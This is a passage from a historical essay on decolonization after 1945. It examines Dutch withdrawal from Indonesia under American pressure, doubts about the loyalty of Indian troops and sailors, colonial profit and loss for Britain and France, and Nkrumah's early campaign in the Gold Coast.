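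Suwondo wrote with other veterans of these forces, and they had an obvious interest in how much difference PETA made. They quote Notosusanto, who thought that an Indonesian army would have fought the Dutch successfully with or without PETA. They also observe that the fierce fighting took place mainly on Java, Bali and Sumatra, where Japan had trained battalions. This is some evidence against Notosusanto, but it proves little by itself because those islands also held most of the Republic's supporters. Without PETA, Indonesians would probably still have resisted, but later and with less skill, and the Dutch might then have reoccupied the main cities before the Republic had an army.

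British troops arrived first, to disarm the Japanese, and clashed with the Republic's forces before withdrawing in stages during 1946. Meanwhile the Republic acted as a government, and its army took on the work of sending home about 35,000 Japanese soldiers and 36,000 Allied prisoners and civilian internees. By the time the Dutch returned in strength, a rival administration had been running much of Java and Sumatra for over a year.

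### Two offensives, 1947 and 1948

The Dutch had strong reasons to want the colony back. Indonesia had contributed almost 14 percent of the Netherlands' prewar national income, directly or indirectly, according to a 1945 estimate. In April 1947 the prime minister, Louis Beel, warned that his country would go bankrupt if it left Indonesia.

The Dutch planned to make Indonesia a federation rather than simply restore the old colony. Under the Linggadjati Agreement of 1946, the Republic was to become one part of it. The Dutch hoped to fill the rest with friendly island governments that would outweigh Sukarno's and accept Dutch supervision. They had local elites to work with, especially outside Java, and many Indonesians fought on their side. When the war ended, the Dutch colonial army still had about 45,000 native soldiers.

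The two sides soon disagreed about what the agreement meant. In July 1947 the Dutch launched Operation Product, an attack they called a "police action." They wanted to weaken the Republic, seize productive land, and show the United States that Indonesia was stable enough for a loan. The offensive went well militarily and won the Dutch concessions in the Renville Agreement of January 1948. But it didn't bring in the income they expected, and it gained the Republic sympathy abroad.

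On 19 December 1948 Dutch paratroopers took the Republic's capital, Yogyakarta, and captured its leading politicians in what looked like a complete victory. The Republic's government returned to the city only after negotiations resumed in 1949, so Thomas can't be right that the Dutch pulled out after twenty-four hours under heavy criticism.

The Republic's commander, General Sudirman, escaped capture. Although seriously ill, he kept moving with his troops and directed a guerrilla war until the two sides settled. Suwondo's group calls the guerrilla war successful. It prevented the Dutch from achieving what they had attacked for, though it did not retake the country. The Dutch held the capital and the president, but they had no one to sign a surrender and could see no end to the fighting.

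### What American pressure achieved

The Netherlands was short of dollars and relied on the Marshall Plan, the American program for rebuilding Western Europe. On 22 December 1948, three days after the attack on Yogyakarta, the agency that ran the plan suspended new authorizations for supplies to Indonesia. According to the Australian Embassy in Washington (1948), the agency said it wanted reasonable assurance that the aid could reach the Indonesian people and contribute to recovery.

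Many accounts treat the American threat to withhold Marshall aid as decisive. USINDO (2011), a society that promotes American–Indonesian relations, says the Dutch made their final decision when the United States threatened to withhold the aid meant for the Netherlands itself. Van der Eng (1988), in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, uses Dutch and American records to dispute this. He shows that neither the offer of aid in 1947 nor the apparent threat to stop it in 1948 kept the Dutch cabinet from attacking.

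He also thinks the December suspension was largely symbolic, according to the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of his article. It did not affect aid to the Netherlands itself, and the agency had already authorized about $61 million of Indonesia's $64 million, so deliveries continued. Washington resisted going further because it wanted the Netherlands to join the Atlantic alliance that became NATO.

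The pressure increased in early 1949. The UN Security Council called for the release of the Republic's leaders and, according to the Roosevelt Institute for American Studies' *Showdown in the East Indies*, a transfer of sovereignty by 1 July 1950. In the US Senate, support grew for an amendment that would have endangered American aid to the Netherlands. On 31 March the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, met the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, who had come to complain that the Americans were singling out his country.

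The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) records Acheson's answer that Americans believed "the Dutch were wrong" and had committed aggression. He said this belief gravely endangered further Marshall aid to the Netherlands, and that without a settlement in Indonesia there was "no chance whatever" that Congress would pay for Dutch military supplies. He presented this as a forecast about Congress and said his administration opposed the amendment. Stikker replied that his government might reconsider signing the Atlantic pact, but as the meeting ended he asked whether he should give his speech after the signing in English or in Dutch.

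Van der Eng's evidence can be reconciled with the usual account. He shows convincingly that the Americans failed to prevent either attack. But by March 1949 Acheson was talking about aid to the Netherlands itself, which mattered far more to the Dutch than the last few million dollars for Indonesia. Van der Eng accepts that American pressure was one of several reasons Dutch policy changed that spring.

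Another reason was that Dutch officials had begun to doubt that they needed the colony. Hans Hirschfeld, who oversaw Marshall aid for the Dutch government, argued that an independent Indonesia could protect Dutch investments better than continued rule could, if it guaranteed property rights and let companies send their profits home. On those terms, the cabinet could withdraw and still keep the investments, which mattered most to it.

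The Republic also gained American support by putting down a Communist rebellion in 1948, which according to USINDO finally convinced the United States that Indonesia was fit for independence. *American Foreign Policy and the End of Dutch Colonial Rule* quotes the diplomat George Kennan, who that December called Indonesia probably the most crucial issue in the struggle with the Kremlin. The Americans feared that a long colonial war would help the Communists, and the guerrillas made sure that the war would be long. The United States put no comparable pressure on France to leave Vietnam, where the French were fighting a Communist-led movement.

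This resembles Galtung's chain of nonviolence, but with guerrillas in place of peaceful protesters. The Indonesians could not hurt the Netherlands enough to force it out quickly, but they could keep the war going until a country the Dutch depended on wanted it to end. If the Indonesian army had dissolved when the politicians were captured, Congress would have had much less to object to. The Netherlands could have fought on for years if it had not needed dollars and an alliance.

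Negotiations resumed in the spring, and the Netherlands transferred sovereignty on 27 December 1949, keeping western New Guinea. Indonesia took over substantial colonial debts and recognized Dutch commercial property. Dutch businesses continued to profit there until Indonesia seized them in 1957, and the bankruptcy that Beel had predicted did not happen.

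## India, 1945–1947: the loyalty of soldiers, sailors and police

The Quit India movement failed in 1942 because Indian soldiers and police obeyed orders. Less than four years later, British officials no longer counted on them to do so again, although the army was undefeated and most units still obeyed.

A government can lose control in this way because it rarely uses most of its force. People obey partly because they expect the troops to fire if ordered, and each soldier obeys partly because he expects the others to obey. These expectations let a small number of foreigners govern an enormous country, but they can collapse without a battle.

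Rulers who begin to doubt a regiment's loyalty have no safe way to test it. The only real test is to order the men to fire on their own people, and if they refuse, other regiments will hear about it. A cautious government will avoid giving such orders and will make concessions it would otherwise have refused. Soldiers who expect the government to leave soon also have little reason to do anything for it that their next employer might hold against them. Talk of leaving can therefore weaken obedience, which makes leaving more urgent.

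Rulers with enough troops of their own can avoid depending on the loyalty of local forces, unless those troops turn against them, as the Portuguese officers who overthrew their government in 1974 did. French conscripts helped defeat a coup in 1961 by disobeying the generals who led it. Local men may also stay loyal, as many Kenyans who fought for Britain in the 1950s did.

### The wartime army and the Indian National Army

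The Second World War made Britain far more dependent on Indian soldiers. In 1939 the Indian Army was already larger than the forces of the four self-governing dominions combined (Willett 2025, *Cawthorn, Auchinleck and British Countermeasures against the Indian National Army*). By 1945 it was the largest volunteer force in the world. According to an official despatch in The Gazette, the army recruited about 60,000 men a month in 1942 and internal trouble did not affect recruitment, so Indians kept enlisting even during the Quit India movement.

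During the war, the army ran short of experienced British officers and commissioned many more Indians. Before the war there were far too few Indian officers to run the army without the British. By the end there were more than 15,000, though only two or three had reached the rank of brigadier, according to the historian Penderel Moon, quoted in *The Soldier's Contribution to Indian Independence* (2015).

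Many of the new officers were nationalists. In 1943 one of them claimed in a letter to military intelligence that 60 percent of Indian officers were strongly nationalist and the rest were dissatisfied with Britain. He was surely guessing at the numbers, but the director of military intelligence, W. J. Cawthorn, thought the letter worth circulating.

Some Indian soldiers had already changed sides. The Japanese captured Captain Mohan Singh in Malaya in late 1941, and he began raising an army from Indian prisoners of war with the support of a Japanese intelligence officer. He soon fell out with the Japanese, who imprisoned him in December 1942. His Indian National Army, or INA, revived in mid-1943 under Subhas Chandra Bose, a leading Indian nationalist. Johnson's *Transitions*, a study of Britain's exit from India, puts its peak strength at 43,000. Some of these men were nationalists, while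 others joined because they feared their captors, had lost trust in their British officers, or resented their conditions of service.

Willett considers the direct military effect of the Indian National Army (INA) negligible, but British commanders took the force very seriously. From 1943 they ran a morale campaign called JOSH, an Urdu word for spirit or enthusiasm. It taught Indian soldiers to think of INA men as "JIFs," members of a Japanese Indian fifth column. By 1945 officers were reporting that their troops despised the INA men.

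The Indian public heard almost nothing about the INA because Cawthorn insisted on a news blackout. The National Archives' *Bose's failure* reproduces a telegram from November 1943 in which the commander-in-chief, General Claude Auchinleck, asked for help in keeping Bose out of Chinese broadcasts too. In August 1944 Ivor Jehu, a brigadier in public relations, warned that the blackout could not outlast the war. He wanted Indians to learn about the INA while it was still fighting beside Japan, but Cawthorn overruled him. As a result, by the time most civilians first heard of the INA, soldiers had spent two years learning to despise it.

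### The Red Fort trials

After the war, the British classified their INA prisoners as white, grey or black, according to how deeply each man was involved. They released or reinstated most of them, but decided to court-martial those suspected of serious atrocities. The early trials attracted little notice. The authorities then moved the trials to the Red Fort in Delhi, a former palace of the Mughal emperors and a symbol of the 1857 rebellion.

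The first trial there began on 5 November 1945. The defendants were three officers: Shah Nawaz Khan, a Muslim; Prem Sahgal, a Hindu; and Gurbaksh Dhillon, a Sikh. According to *How the British Raj ultimately fell to INA trials* (Basu, 2017), Auchinleck had reported a few days earlier that the army would accept the trials because most of its men thought the INA were traitors. Johnson also finds that many regular soldiers wanted the INA punished, so Auchinleck had some reason for his view of the army, but he had misjudged the civilians.

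The British tried a Muslim, a Hindu and a Sikh together, which gave the three religious communities a common cause. Congress leaders organized the defense and presented the INA as an army that had fought for India's freedom. The Muslim League also supported the prisoners, although it wanted a separate Muslim state and agreed with Congress about very little.

The court convicted all three of waging war against the king and sentenced them to transportation for life (exile to a penal settlement). At the start of January 1946 Auchinleck remitted this sentence and freed them. He confirmed only their dismissal and loss of back pay, according to Papers Past's *Indian Officers' Sentence Remitted*. The same article describes a crowd garlanding the three men and lifting them onto a car to make speeches.

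Enforcing the sentences would have risked much worse unrest, but by freeing the men Auchinleck suggested that a soldier could join the enemy and lose little more than his job. Some Indian soldiers agreed with his decision, while others thought he had condoned treason. The trials continued, and in February several people died in Calcutta during demonstrations over them. Auchinleck also reduced another INA officer's sentence that month from transportation for life to seven years in prison, as the Indian Daily Mail (1946) reported.

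### The naval mutiny of February 1946

The first servicemen to strike in 1946 were British. From 22 January, men at several dozen air force stations refused to work, mainly because Britain was taking so long to send them home. Some Indian air force units also took part.

The naval mutiny began on 18 February at HMIS Talwar, a shore establishment in Bombay where the Royal Indian Navy trained its signalers. The ratings, or ordinary sailors, went on strike. By the next day the strike had reached the navy's barracks and ships in the harbor, and it later spread to Karachi and Calcutta. More than 10,000 sailors joined, on 56 ships and at shore bases. They asked for better pay and conditions, but also for the release of INA prisoners and the withdrawal of Indian troops from Indonesia.

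A year earlier at Blitar, the Japanese had stopped a mutiny from spreading by preventing Indonesian battalions from communicating with one another. The British could hardly do the same with naval signalers, who handled the navy's communications.

But the sailors had no central command, and neither main party wanted them to win. Vallabhbhai Patel of Congress and Muhammad Ali Jinnah of the Muslim League both urged them to surrender, and they did so within about a week. Congress probably expected to run the armed forces soon and did not want to take over a navy whose sailors chose which orders to follow.

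The violence on land was much worse. Patel had appealed against a general strike in Bombay, but Communists and others called one anyway, according to press reports collected in *Mutiny in India! (1946)*. The Indian Express' *Bombay Comparatively Quieter* (1946) reported that the riots that followed left 210 dead and 1,017 injured. The authorities brought in British troops, but Indian troops also took up positions around the city and helped put down Indian crowds, even in the week of the mutiny.

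Soldiers at the army's signals training center in Jubbulpore, in central India, mutinied less than two weeks after the naval mutiny, according to *The STC Mutiny* (2015). Some policemen had also joined the unrest.

### What British officials concluded

On 22 March the viceroy, Lord Wavell, listed these events in a letter to King George VI. The unrest in the army disturbed him most, although it was so far almost entirely in the technical branches. He and Auchinleck both thought that the great majority of the army was still sound, but Wavell feared that Congress and the Muslim League could quickly shake its loyalty if they tried.

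J. A. Thorne, the member of Wavell's council responsible for home affairs, was gloomier. He wrote in April that the services had been nearly 100 percent staunch in 1942 but would not be next time, and that some units might not fire on a mob. Auchinleck then asked his new director of military intelligence, Brigadier O'Brien, to assess each branch. The table summarizes what O'Brien expected if Congress started widespread disturbances:

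| Force | Expected reliability |
|---|---|
| Armored corps, artillery, engineers and infantry | Mostly dependable, if their Indian officers stayed loyal |
| Signal corps | Not reliable at present |
| Army support services | Not to be relied on against rioters |
| Royal Indian Navy | Not reliable at present |
| Royal Indian Air Force | Doubtful |

Auchinleck broadly agreed. The branches that O'Brien still trusted did most of the fighting, but his trust depended on their Indian officers, most of whom the army had commissioned during the war. He also thought the Indian forces would fall apart if religious violence turned into a jihad, or Muslim holy war.

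In June 1946 the Chiefs of Staff in London called the reliability of the whole Indian Army, including its Gurkha soldiers from Nepal, "open to serious doubt." They wrote in haste and did not consult headquarters in India. But they wanted to keep the use of India's bases and manpower, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard India would be to hold.

Such doubts were already making officials cautious. When Jawaharlal Nehru of Congress was due to visit Singapore in 1946, the local authorities proposed confining Indian troops to barracks, as Lord Mountbatten recalled in a lecture published by King's College London. They apparently did not want to test how the soldiers would behave around a nationalist leader.

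Britain had few men of its own to send instead. According to a June estimate, controlling serious disorder would require three more brigade groups and five air transport squadrons even if the Indian Army stayed loyal. If it turned against the British, they would have to replace much of it while their own conscripts were demanding to go home. The Indian Army was also shrinking. Auchinleck thought 800,000 men were too few for its security work, but the plan was to cut it to 340,000 by mid-1947.

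In August 1946, a day of protest called by the Muslim League ended in fighting between Hindus and Muslims that killed some 4,000 people. After that, officials who had worried that Indian troops would side with Congress against the British began to fear that Hindu and Muslim troops would take sides against each other.

In September Wavell wrote that the police and junior officials knew that British control would soon end, and were looking to "new masters." He saw the same problem in the army, but much less of it. He thought that provincial governors could now impose their decisions only through "persuasion and bluff," and that Britain could enforce its will for another eighteen months at best.

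On 10 December the Cabinet similarly concluded that the Indian Army could not fairly be expected to keep order in something close to a civil war, and that neither the army nor the administration could restore firm British rule. At the end of the month Wavell wrote in his journal that the British were "simply running on the momentum of our previous prestige." He had doubts about the police in some provinces, but the army still seemed unaffected.

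### Did wavering loyalty end British rule?

Basu thinks that the INA trials brought down British rule. People who share this view often cite a remark by Clement Attlee, the prime minister who gave up India. In 1956 he supposedly told P. B. Chakraborty, the acting governor of West Bengal, that doubt about the army's reliability was the main reason Britain left so hastily, and that Gandhi's influence was marginal by then. This is Chakraborty's account of a private conversation, though a column in The Asian Age treats it as fact. His report about the army is consistent with the Cabinet's conclusion of December 1946, but his word is the only evidence that Attlee dismissed Gandhi's influence.

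Other historians give the trials a smaller role. Willett argues that the trials sped up the British departure, and that the blackout was partly to blame for the public anger. Johnson argues that unrest in India and new priorities in Britain worked together, and so rejects the choice between a nationalist victory and a decision made in London.

Events before the mutinies suggest that Britain was leaving anyway. In 1942 it had offered India self-government after the war, and Attlee's Labour government, which took office in 1945, was far more willing to grant it than Churchill had been. Moon adds that the war had removed two of the old reasons for staying. Britain had worried that an independent India would refuse to repay its debts, but by the end of the war it owed India more than £1,000 million. India had also lacked enough trained officers to defend itself, and the 15,000 new ones made the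 army easier to hand over, even though Britain could rely on it less.

The best evidence on how much loyalty mattered is a telegram sent to Attlee in June 1946 by Wavell and the three ministers of the Cabinet Mission, who were in India to negotiate a transfer of power. They advised that Britain could suppress a mass movement led by Congress only if the Indian Army stayed loyal, which they doubted. They also thought that suppression would achieve nothing unless Britain meant to stay for another ten to twenty years, an objection that would have applied even if the army had stayed loyal.

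Doubts about loyalty therefore strongly influenced when Britain left and on what terms, though they probably didn't determine whether it left. They made it too risky to stay until the parties agreed or until Britain had secured the bases the Chiefs of Staff wanted. In February 1947 Attlee's government set June 1948 as the latest date for independence. Mountbatten, who replaced Wavell as viceroy, brought it forward to August 1947, as Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs fought one another and the British lost their remaining control.

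Most of the army obeyed orders until the end of British rule. Johnson finds that it held together even while the British divided it between India and Pakistan. In the Punjab, a force of Hindu, Muslim and Sikh soldiers stayed mostly impartial during massacres in which many police units took part. Around half a million people died across the partitioned country. The officials were right to distrust the police, and perhaps too pessimistic about the army. But the army's last orders were to protect refugees and separate rival communities. The British never ordered it to suppress another uprising like Quit India, so nobody knows whether it would have obeyed.

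## Britain and France after 1945: whether the colonies paid

In 1947 the British cabinet, desperately short of money, gave up India while tightening Britain's hold on Malaya and much of Africa. France, also nearly broke, began spending far more on its empire than it ever had.

The simplest explanation of why rulers stay or leave is that they compare what a colony brings in with what it costs. On this view, they stay as long as:

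*benefits of rule > administration + coercion + concessions*

Administration covers officials, roads and schools, and coercion covers soldiers and police. Concessions are whatever people in the colony can successfully demand, such as higher wages. They can affect most of these terms. A boycott lowers the benefits, a revolt raises the cost of coercion, and a successful strike raises the cost of concessions.

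The benefits of a colony should include only what the ruler would lose by leaving. If British firms could go on buying cocoa from an independent Gold Coast at the same price, cocoa was no reason to stay. Hirschfeld made this argument about Dutch investments in Indonesia.

### Who gained and who paid

The people who benefit from a colony are often not the people who pay for it. In 1902 the English critic John Hobson argued that the empire let the British upper class invest its capital abroad at the expense of British workers. The economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback later found that before 1914 British taxpayers paid heavily to defend an empire that mostly benefited the gentry and some London businessmen. *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024) reviews this debate and notes that critics thought the military bill was overstated. One critic, Paul Kennedy,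 accepted that the argument about cost might hold better for the 1930s, and better still for the 1950s.

French settlers benefited greatly from the empire. In 1925 Europeans made up 9 percent of the population of French North Africa and received 49 percent of its income. In Indochina they made up about 0.1 percent of the population and received 9 percent of the income. Trading firms also gained, because growers in French Africa had few other buyers and had to accept prices well below competitive levels, according to *Measuring extractive institutions*.

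Ordinary taxpayers in France received little of this money but still helped to pay for the army. A colony could therefore lose money for the state and still have powerful defenders.

### Britain's need for dollars

Britain ended the war owing more than £3,000 million in sterling, including its debt to India, and most of this was not ordinary borrowing. Britain had paid for Indian goods and military services by crediting India's account in London, then restricted how India could use the credit.

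Britain needed these restrictions because its creditors would otherwise have exchanged much of their sterling for dollars to buy American goods. In July 1946 the US Congress approved a loan to Britain of $3.75 billion, but one condition was that Britain make sterling convertible into dollars for current trade within a year. Britain did so on 15 July 1947, but lost dollars so quickly that it ended convertibility after five weeks, during which India became independent.

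Some of the remaining colonies could help because they sold goods that Americans wanted. Malaya earned the most dollars, from rubber and tin, and the Gold Coast earned dollars from cocoa. When an American company bought Malayan rubber, the dollars went into a common pool in London, and Malaya received sterling in exchange. Britain limited how much the colonies could import from outside the sterling area. In the Gold Coast, a government marketing board bought the cocoa crop, usually for much less than the world price, and kept much of the surplus in London.

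The colonies were in effect lending to Britain through their sterling balances, which passed £1,000 million by the mid-1950s. The chancellor told the Commons in July 1957 that the British government had lent colonial governments £29 million over the previous eleven years (Hansard). Britain also gave development grants, including £120 million that Parliament promised in 1945 for the next ten years, but these were much smaller than the balances. King's Collections' *Anti-imperialist cynicism* records that in 1955 a reader of one British-sponsored African publication asked whether this "kindness" was not "more than cancelled out" by British control of economic policy.

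An independent government could have kept its own dollars or spent its sterling balances sooner, so Britain had more to lose than usual by leaving in the late 1940s. It responded by sending out more officials and agricultural experts and investing in large schemes, such as a plan to grow groundnuts in Tanganyika, which failed within five years. The historians Anthony Low and John Lonsdale later called this the "second colonial occupation." Officials interfered far more in the lives of African farmers, many of whom turned to nationalist parties.

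Smith and Jeppesen conclude in *Britain, France and the Decolonization of Africa* (2017) that colonial resources and markets never gave European economies the boost that planners wanted. By the late 1950s, the costs of empire seemed to be overtaking the benefits. The dollar shortage had also eased, and at the end of 1958 Britain made sterling convertible again for foreign holders. Britain's main financial reason for holding on to Malaya and the Gold Coast was therefore disappearing around the time they became independent in 1957.

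### Macmillan's profit and loss account

British ministers considered prestige as well as money when they thought about the empire. In a 1952 Cabinet paper (in file *CAB129-53*), the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, warned that giving up Britain's position in any region might hurt its trade, and that once a country's prestige starts to slide, "there is no knowing where it will stop." Nobody could put a figure on this damage, but the risk of it gave ministers a reason to keep colonies that lost money.

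Harold Macmillan moved from the Treasury to become prime minister in January 1957, soon after a run on sterling helped end the Suez operation. Within weeks he asked officials for "something like a profit and loss account" for each colony. He also wanted them to weigh the financial results against political and strategic considerations.

They answered in September that the economic arguments for and against leaving were fairly evenly balanced, and that Britain's economic interests were unlikely to settle whether a territory should become independent. According to BDEEP, a published series of British documents on the end of empire, officials rebuffed Macmillan's initiative. He had to put aside hope of faster transfers of power, except in Cyprus, until he won the October 1959 election. After that, according to the series, the empire "unravelled instantly and without remission."

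Nothing in the accounts obviously changed sharply between 1957 and 1960, so profit and loss probably didn't determine the timing of Britain's withdrawal. The review suggests that money had become a weak reason to stay, which made it easier for other pressures to push Britain out. Macmillan may also have made up his mind before he asked for the review and wanted the figures as political cover, but the request alone isn't enough evidence of that.

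### Did France lose money?

French historians have disagreed about the costs of empire more sharply than British officials did. Jacques Marseille argued in *Empire colonial et capitalisme français* (1984) that the colonies became a burden on France. Except for Indochina, French colonies usually imported more than they exported, so money must have come in from outside to pay for the extra imports. Marseille concluded that France had supplied it through grants, loans and private investment.

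He also thought the empire had slowed the modernization of French industry. Companies that could sell in protected colonial markets had less reason to innovate, and the capital invested in the colonies would have earned more at home.

In *The Black Man's Burden*, Huillery (2014) used government accounts rather than trade figures and studied only French West Africa. She found that the territory accounted for 0.29 percent of French public spending on average, including 0.05 percentage points for its development. French taxpayers supplied about 2 percent of French West Africa's public revenue.

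Africans paid almost all the rest. Huillery's 2009 draft of *The Black Man's Burden* explains that a French law of 1900 required each colony to cover its own running costs, including the salaries of French teachers, doctors and administrators. French officials were expensive. Eight governors with their staffs and about 120 district administrators together took up more than 13 percent of local public spending, according to a passage from the published study quoted in *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*.

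West Africa could have been unusually cheap, and Huillery herself suspected that France had been more generous to Algeria. She and three other economists, Cogneau and colleagues, therefore went through the accounts of nearly the whole French empire from 1833 to 1962. The average cost was 1.3 percent of French GDP, and 82 percent of it was military. But the average conceals a big change after 1945:

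| Period | French public spending on the empire, as a share of French GDP |
|---|---|
| 1833–1869 | 0.36% |
| 1870–1919 | 0.52% |
| 1920–1939 | 0.62% |
| 1946–1962 | 3.18% |

Most of the increase paid for the wars in Indochina and Algeria. Civil subsidies also rose, to 0.45 percent of French GDP, as France tried to win back support with public investment. The Marshall Plan paid for about 17 percent of these subsidies between 1947 and 1952.

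These results help explain why Marseille and Huillery disagreed. Marseille inferred French subsidies from the trade deficits, but Cogneau and colleagues found that military spending could account for most of the money. The deficits averaged 5.1 percent of colonial GDP, while French military spending inside the colonies, including soldiers' pay, averaged 6.7 percent. Private money worth about 4.5 percent of colonial GDP flowed out each year, probably as profits and settlers' savings. This figure is shaky because it is what remained after the economists subtracted everything they could measure. With French customs data, it falls to 3.4 percent.

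Marseille and Huillery also asked different questions. Public accounts can show that West Africa cost French taxpayers very little, but not whether protected markets made French manufacturers lazy, so Marseille could be wrong about the subsidies and still right about the manufacturers. However, later research on North Africa contradicts his related claim that French investments in the colonies became less profitable after the war.

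When a government decides whether to stay in a colony, money spent on regiments counts as much as money spent on hospitals. Marseille was therefore right that the empire had become expensive by the 1950s, but most of the expense came from fighting people who wanted to leave it. The new estimates also leave out much of the burden on the colonized. *L'empire bon marché, une excellente affaire*, a review of Cogneau's work, points out that French rule was not cheap for them, partly because their taxes rose.

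The order in which France left its colonies was nearly the opposite of what we would expect if cost alone had decided it. Algeria, the most expensive colony, took half of all colonial spending over the whole period, and France held it until 1962. West Africa and Togo together cost 0.09 percent of French GDP, according to DIAL's *Un empire à bas coût ?* (2026), a summary by the same four economists, and France had let nearly all of this territory go by the end of 1960. But past accounts don't show what officials expected to pay in the future.

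### What equality would have cost

The historian Frederick Cooper argues in *Decolonization and African Society* (1996) that African workers made the empire more expensive by demanding what it had promised them. In 1946 France abolished forced labor in its African colonies and made their people citizens. Officials wanted a stable, skilled workforce and began to describe African workers as workers like any others. African unions replied that their members should then get the same pay and family allowances as French workers.

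The railways of French West Africa were the biggest test. Most African railwaymen were "auxiliaries," who had few benefits and little job security even after years of work. Their union, led by Ibrahima Sarr, demanded a single staff structure for Africans and Europeans. Management accepted the principle in 1947 after a short strike, but the two sides could not agree on how many auxiliaries would join the new structure, when they would join, or what benefits they would get.

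On 10 October 1947 nearly 20,000 men stopped work. They survived partly on food from relatives in the countryside and gifts from local merchants. The management hired replacements and kept some trains running. The workers in the Ivory Coast went back in January, but the others held out until 19 March 1948. The government prosecuted some of the leaders but did not try to break the union by mass arrests, apparently because it feared losing the skilled workforce it was trying to build.

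The settlement gave workers a 20 percent raise and protection from punishment for striking, but not everything they had asked for on housing. Many auxiliaries moved into the regular staff over the next few years. As with the local movements in India, the rulers could make these concessions without leaving.

Other workers made similar claims. A law of 1950 gave African civil servants much the same benefits as French ones, and a labor code of 1952 gave wage workers across French Africa a 40-hour week and paid vacations. Each concession made the next harder to refuse, because France claimed to treat its citizens equally. In 1956 Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a former minister for overseas France, told the National Assembly that equalizing living standards throughout the empire would lower those of the French by at least a quarter.

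Teitgen's figure was a politician's estimate, but he was right that equality would be expensive. DIAL calculates that equal public spending per person would have required transfers 17 to 200 times as large as those France made. France was never likely to pay this, but refusing meant admitting that Africans were not equal citizens, and their equal citizenship was the main argument France had left for keeping its African colonies.

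Cooper thinks this dilemma helps explain the *loi-cadre*, a framework law of 1956 that gave elected African governments control of many local budgets. Unions now had to take their claims to African ministers, who would have to raise the money from African taxpayers. By then many people in France agreed with the journalist Raymond Cartier that money spent on Africa would do more good at home, a view known as cartierism. France also expected to keep much of its influence after leaving, partly through the CFA franc, a currency tied to the French franc.

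This explains the timing better than the average cost of West Africa does, since it accounts for why France gave up colonies that had been so cheap. But it rests on what officials feared rather than what they had paid. It also applies less well to Britain, which never promised its African subjects equality with people in Britain, though governing its colonies became more expensive too. In both British and French West Africa, government spending per person quadrupled in real terms between 1940 and 1955.

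### Why conquest stopped paying

Britain and France gave up most of their colonies within a few years of each other, although one had been short of dollars and the other had promised equality. The political scientist Erik Gartzke and the economist Dominic Rohner look for a more general cause in *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development* (2011). Their theory goes roughly as follows:

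1. A new technology gives some countries a large military advantage, and they conquer others cheaply.
2. The advantage shrinks as the conquered acquire similar weapons and methods.
3. Economic growth makes labor more expensive in the conquering countries. Occupation takes a lot of soldiers and officials, so its cost rises.
4. Growth also makes conquest less rewarding, because rich economies rely less on land and minerals, which are easy to seize, and more on skills and complex production.
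5. Open trade lets a country buy the raw materials that it once had to control, provided that other powers don't shut it out.

The first two steps could explain why empires rise and fall repeatedly. The later steps are meant to explain why the European empires, unlike most earlier empires, had no successors.

Britain's behavior fits the last step quite well. In the late 1940s it could not freely buy what it needed from the United States, so colonies that earned dollars became more valuable. As trade opened up in the 1950s, their value fell. France fits less well, since it grew richer throughout the 1950s while sending hundreds of thousands of conscripts to Algeria. The theory can accommodate this if settlers had enough political influence to make others pay, but then it has to explain politics as well as costs.

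This explanation is also hard to test. Wages, trade, the spread of weapons, and ideas about race and self-government all changed over the same few decades, so a rough match in timing supports several explanations.

Gartzke and Rohner warn that territorial conquest could return if new technology made occupation cheaper. If a small force could watch and control a large population, seizing territory might become profitable again even if it yielded no more than before. How much this would help a ruler depends on what he wants from the territory. Cheaper soldiers would not have ended the rail strike in West Africa, because the government needed skilled men to run the trains.

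## The Gold Coast and Vietnam: acquiring the rulers' education, organization and weapons

Gartzke and Rohner expect an empire's advantage to shrink as the people it conquered acquire similar weapons and methods. Vietnam closely fits this expectation. In 1954 a Vietnamese army shelled a French garrison into surrender. In the Gold Coast, Kwame Nkrumah's party used newspapers, party branches and elections instead of fighting the British, and in 1957 the colony became independent as Ghana.

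Colonial governments could hardly avoid passing on some of these skills. Officials from the home country were too few and too expensive to fill every post, so governments and missions taught local people to keep accounts, run classrooms, argue cases in court and drill as soldiers. The same skills were useful to the government's opponents, since a clerk who could keep official files could also keep a party's membership list. Governments could restrict schooling, but this left them with fewer clerks to employ.

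### Nkrumah and the Gold Coast

Nkrumah trained as a teacher at a government college in the Gold Coast. In 1935 he left for the United States, where Britain could not limit the number of college places as it could in Accra. He took degrees at Lincoln University, a Black college in Pennsylvania, and at the University of Pennsylvania. He moved to London in 1945 and helped organize a Pan-African Congress in Manchester that year.

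In August 1947 a wealthy merchant and a group of lawyers founded the United Gold Coast Convention, which sought self-government "in the shortest possible time." They invited Nkrumah home to be its secretary.

On 28 February 1948 former soldiers marched through Accra to deliver a petition. Their leaders had agreed on a route with the police, but the marchers left it, and the police stopped them at a crossroads at least a mile away. The police opened fire and killed three of them, and riots and looting followed. According to Hansard (1948), the governor asked for battalions of the Nigeria Regiment, so Britain was relying on soldiers from one African colony to keep order in another. He also detained Nkrumah and five other leaders of the Convention without trial for about a month, which made them national heroes.

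Britain sent a lawyer, a trade unionist and the head of an Oxford college to investigate, as *One British Archive* describes. Many people in Accra told them that the shooting had caused the riots. But Watson, Dalgleish and Murray (1948) also pointed to high prices in their *Report of the Commission of Enquiry into the Disturbances*. A boycott of European shops had just ended in return for price cuts, which took effect on the day of the march and disappointed shoppers. The shooting probably set off riots for which people already had other reasons.

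Watson and colleagues found a universal feeling that Africanization, the policy of appointing Africans to government posts, was "merely a promise." People suspected officials of slowing education to delay Africanization. People had also noticed that India, Burma and Ceylon now governed themselves. The three commissioners spent only a month in the colony, but they heard 81 witnesses at formal sessions and received 187 written submissions. The parties could bring lawyers, and the press received daily transcripts, so the inquiry gave the nationalists a public platform that they knew how to use.

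Britain then asked a committee of Africans to propose a new constitution. Nkrumah did not wait for the proposal but started a newspaper, the *Accra Evening News*. In June 1949 he broke with the Convention's cautious lawyers and founded the Convention People's Party (CPP), which demanded self-government at once. The CPP was a mass party with local branches, a European form of organization, but Nkrumah filled it with people the lawyers had mostly ignored, such as market women and young men with only a few years of school.

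Nkrumah borrowed noncooperation from Gandhi and called it Positive Action. The Trades Union Congress began a general strike on 6 January 1950, and Nkrumah launched the wider campaign two days later. The government declared an emergency and arrested the leaders, the strike soon collapsed, and Nkrumah went to prison. The consent theory of power had failed another test, much more quickly than in the Indian campaigns.

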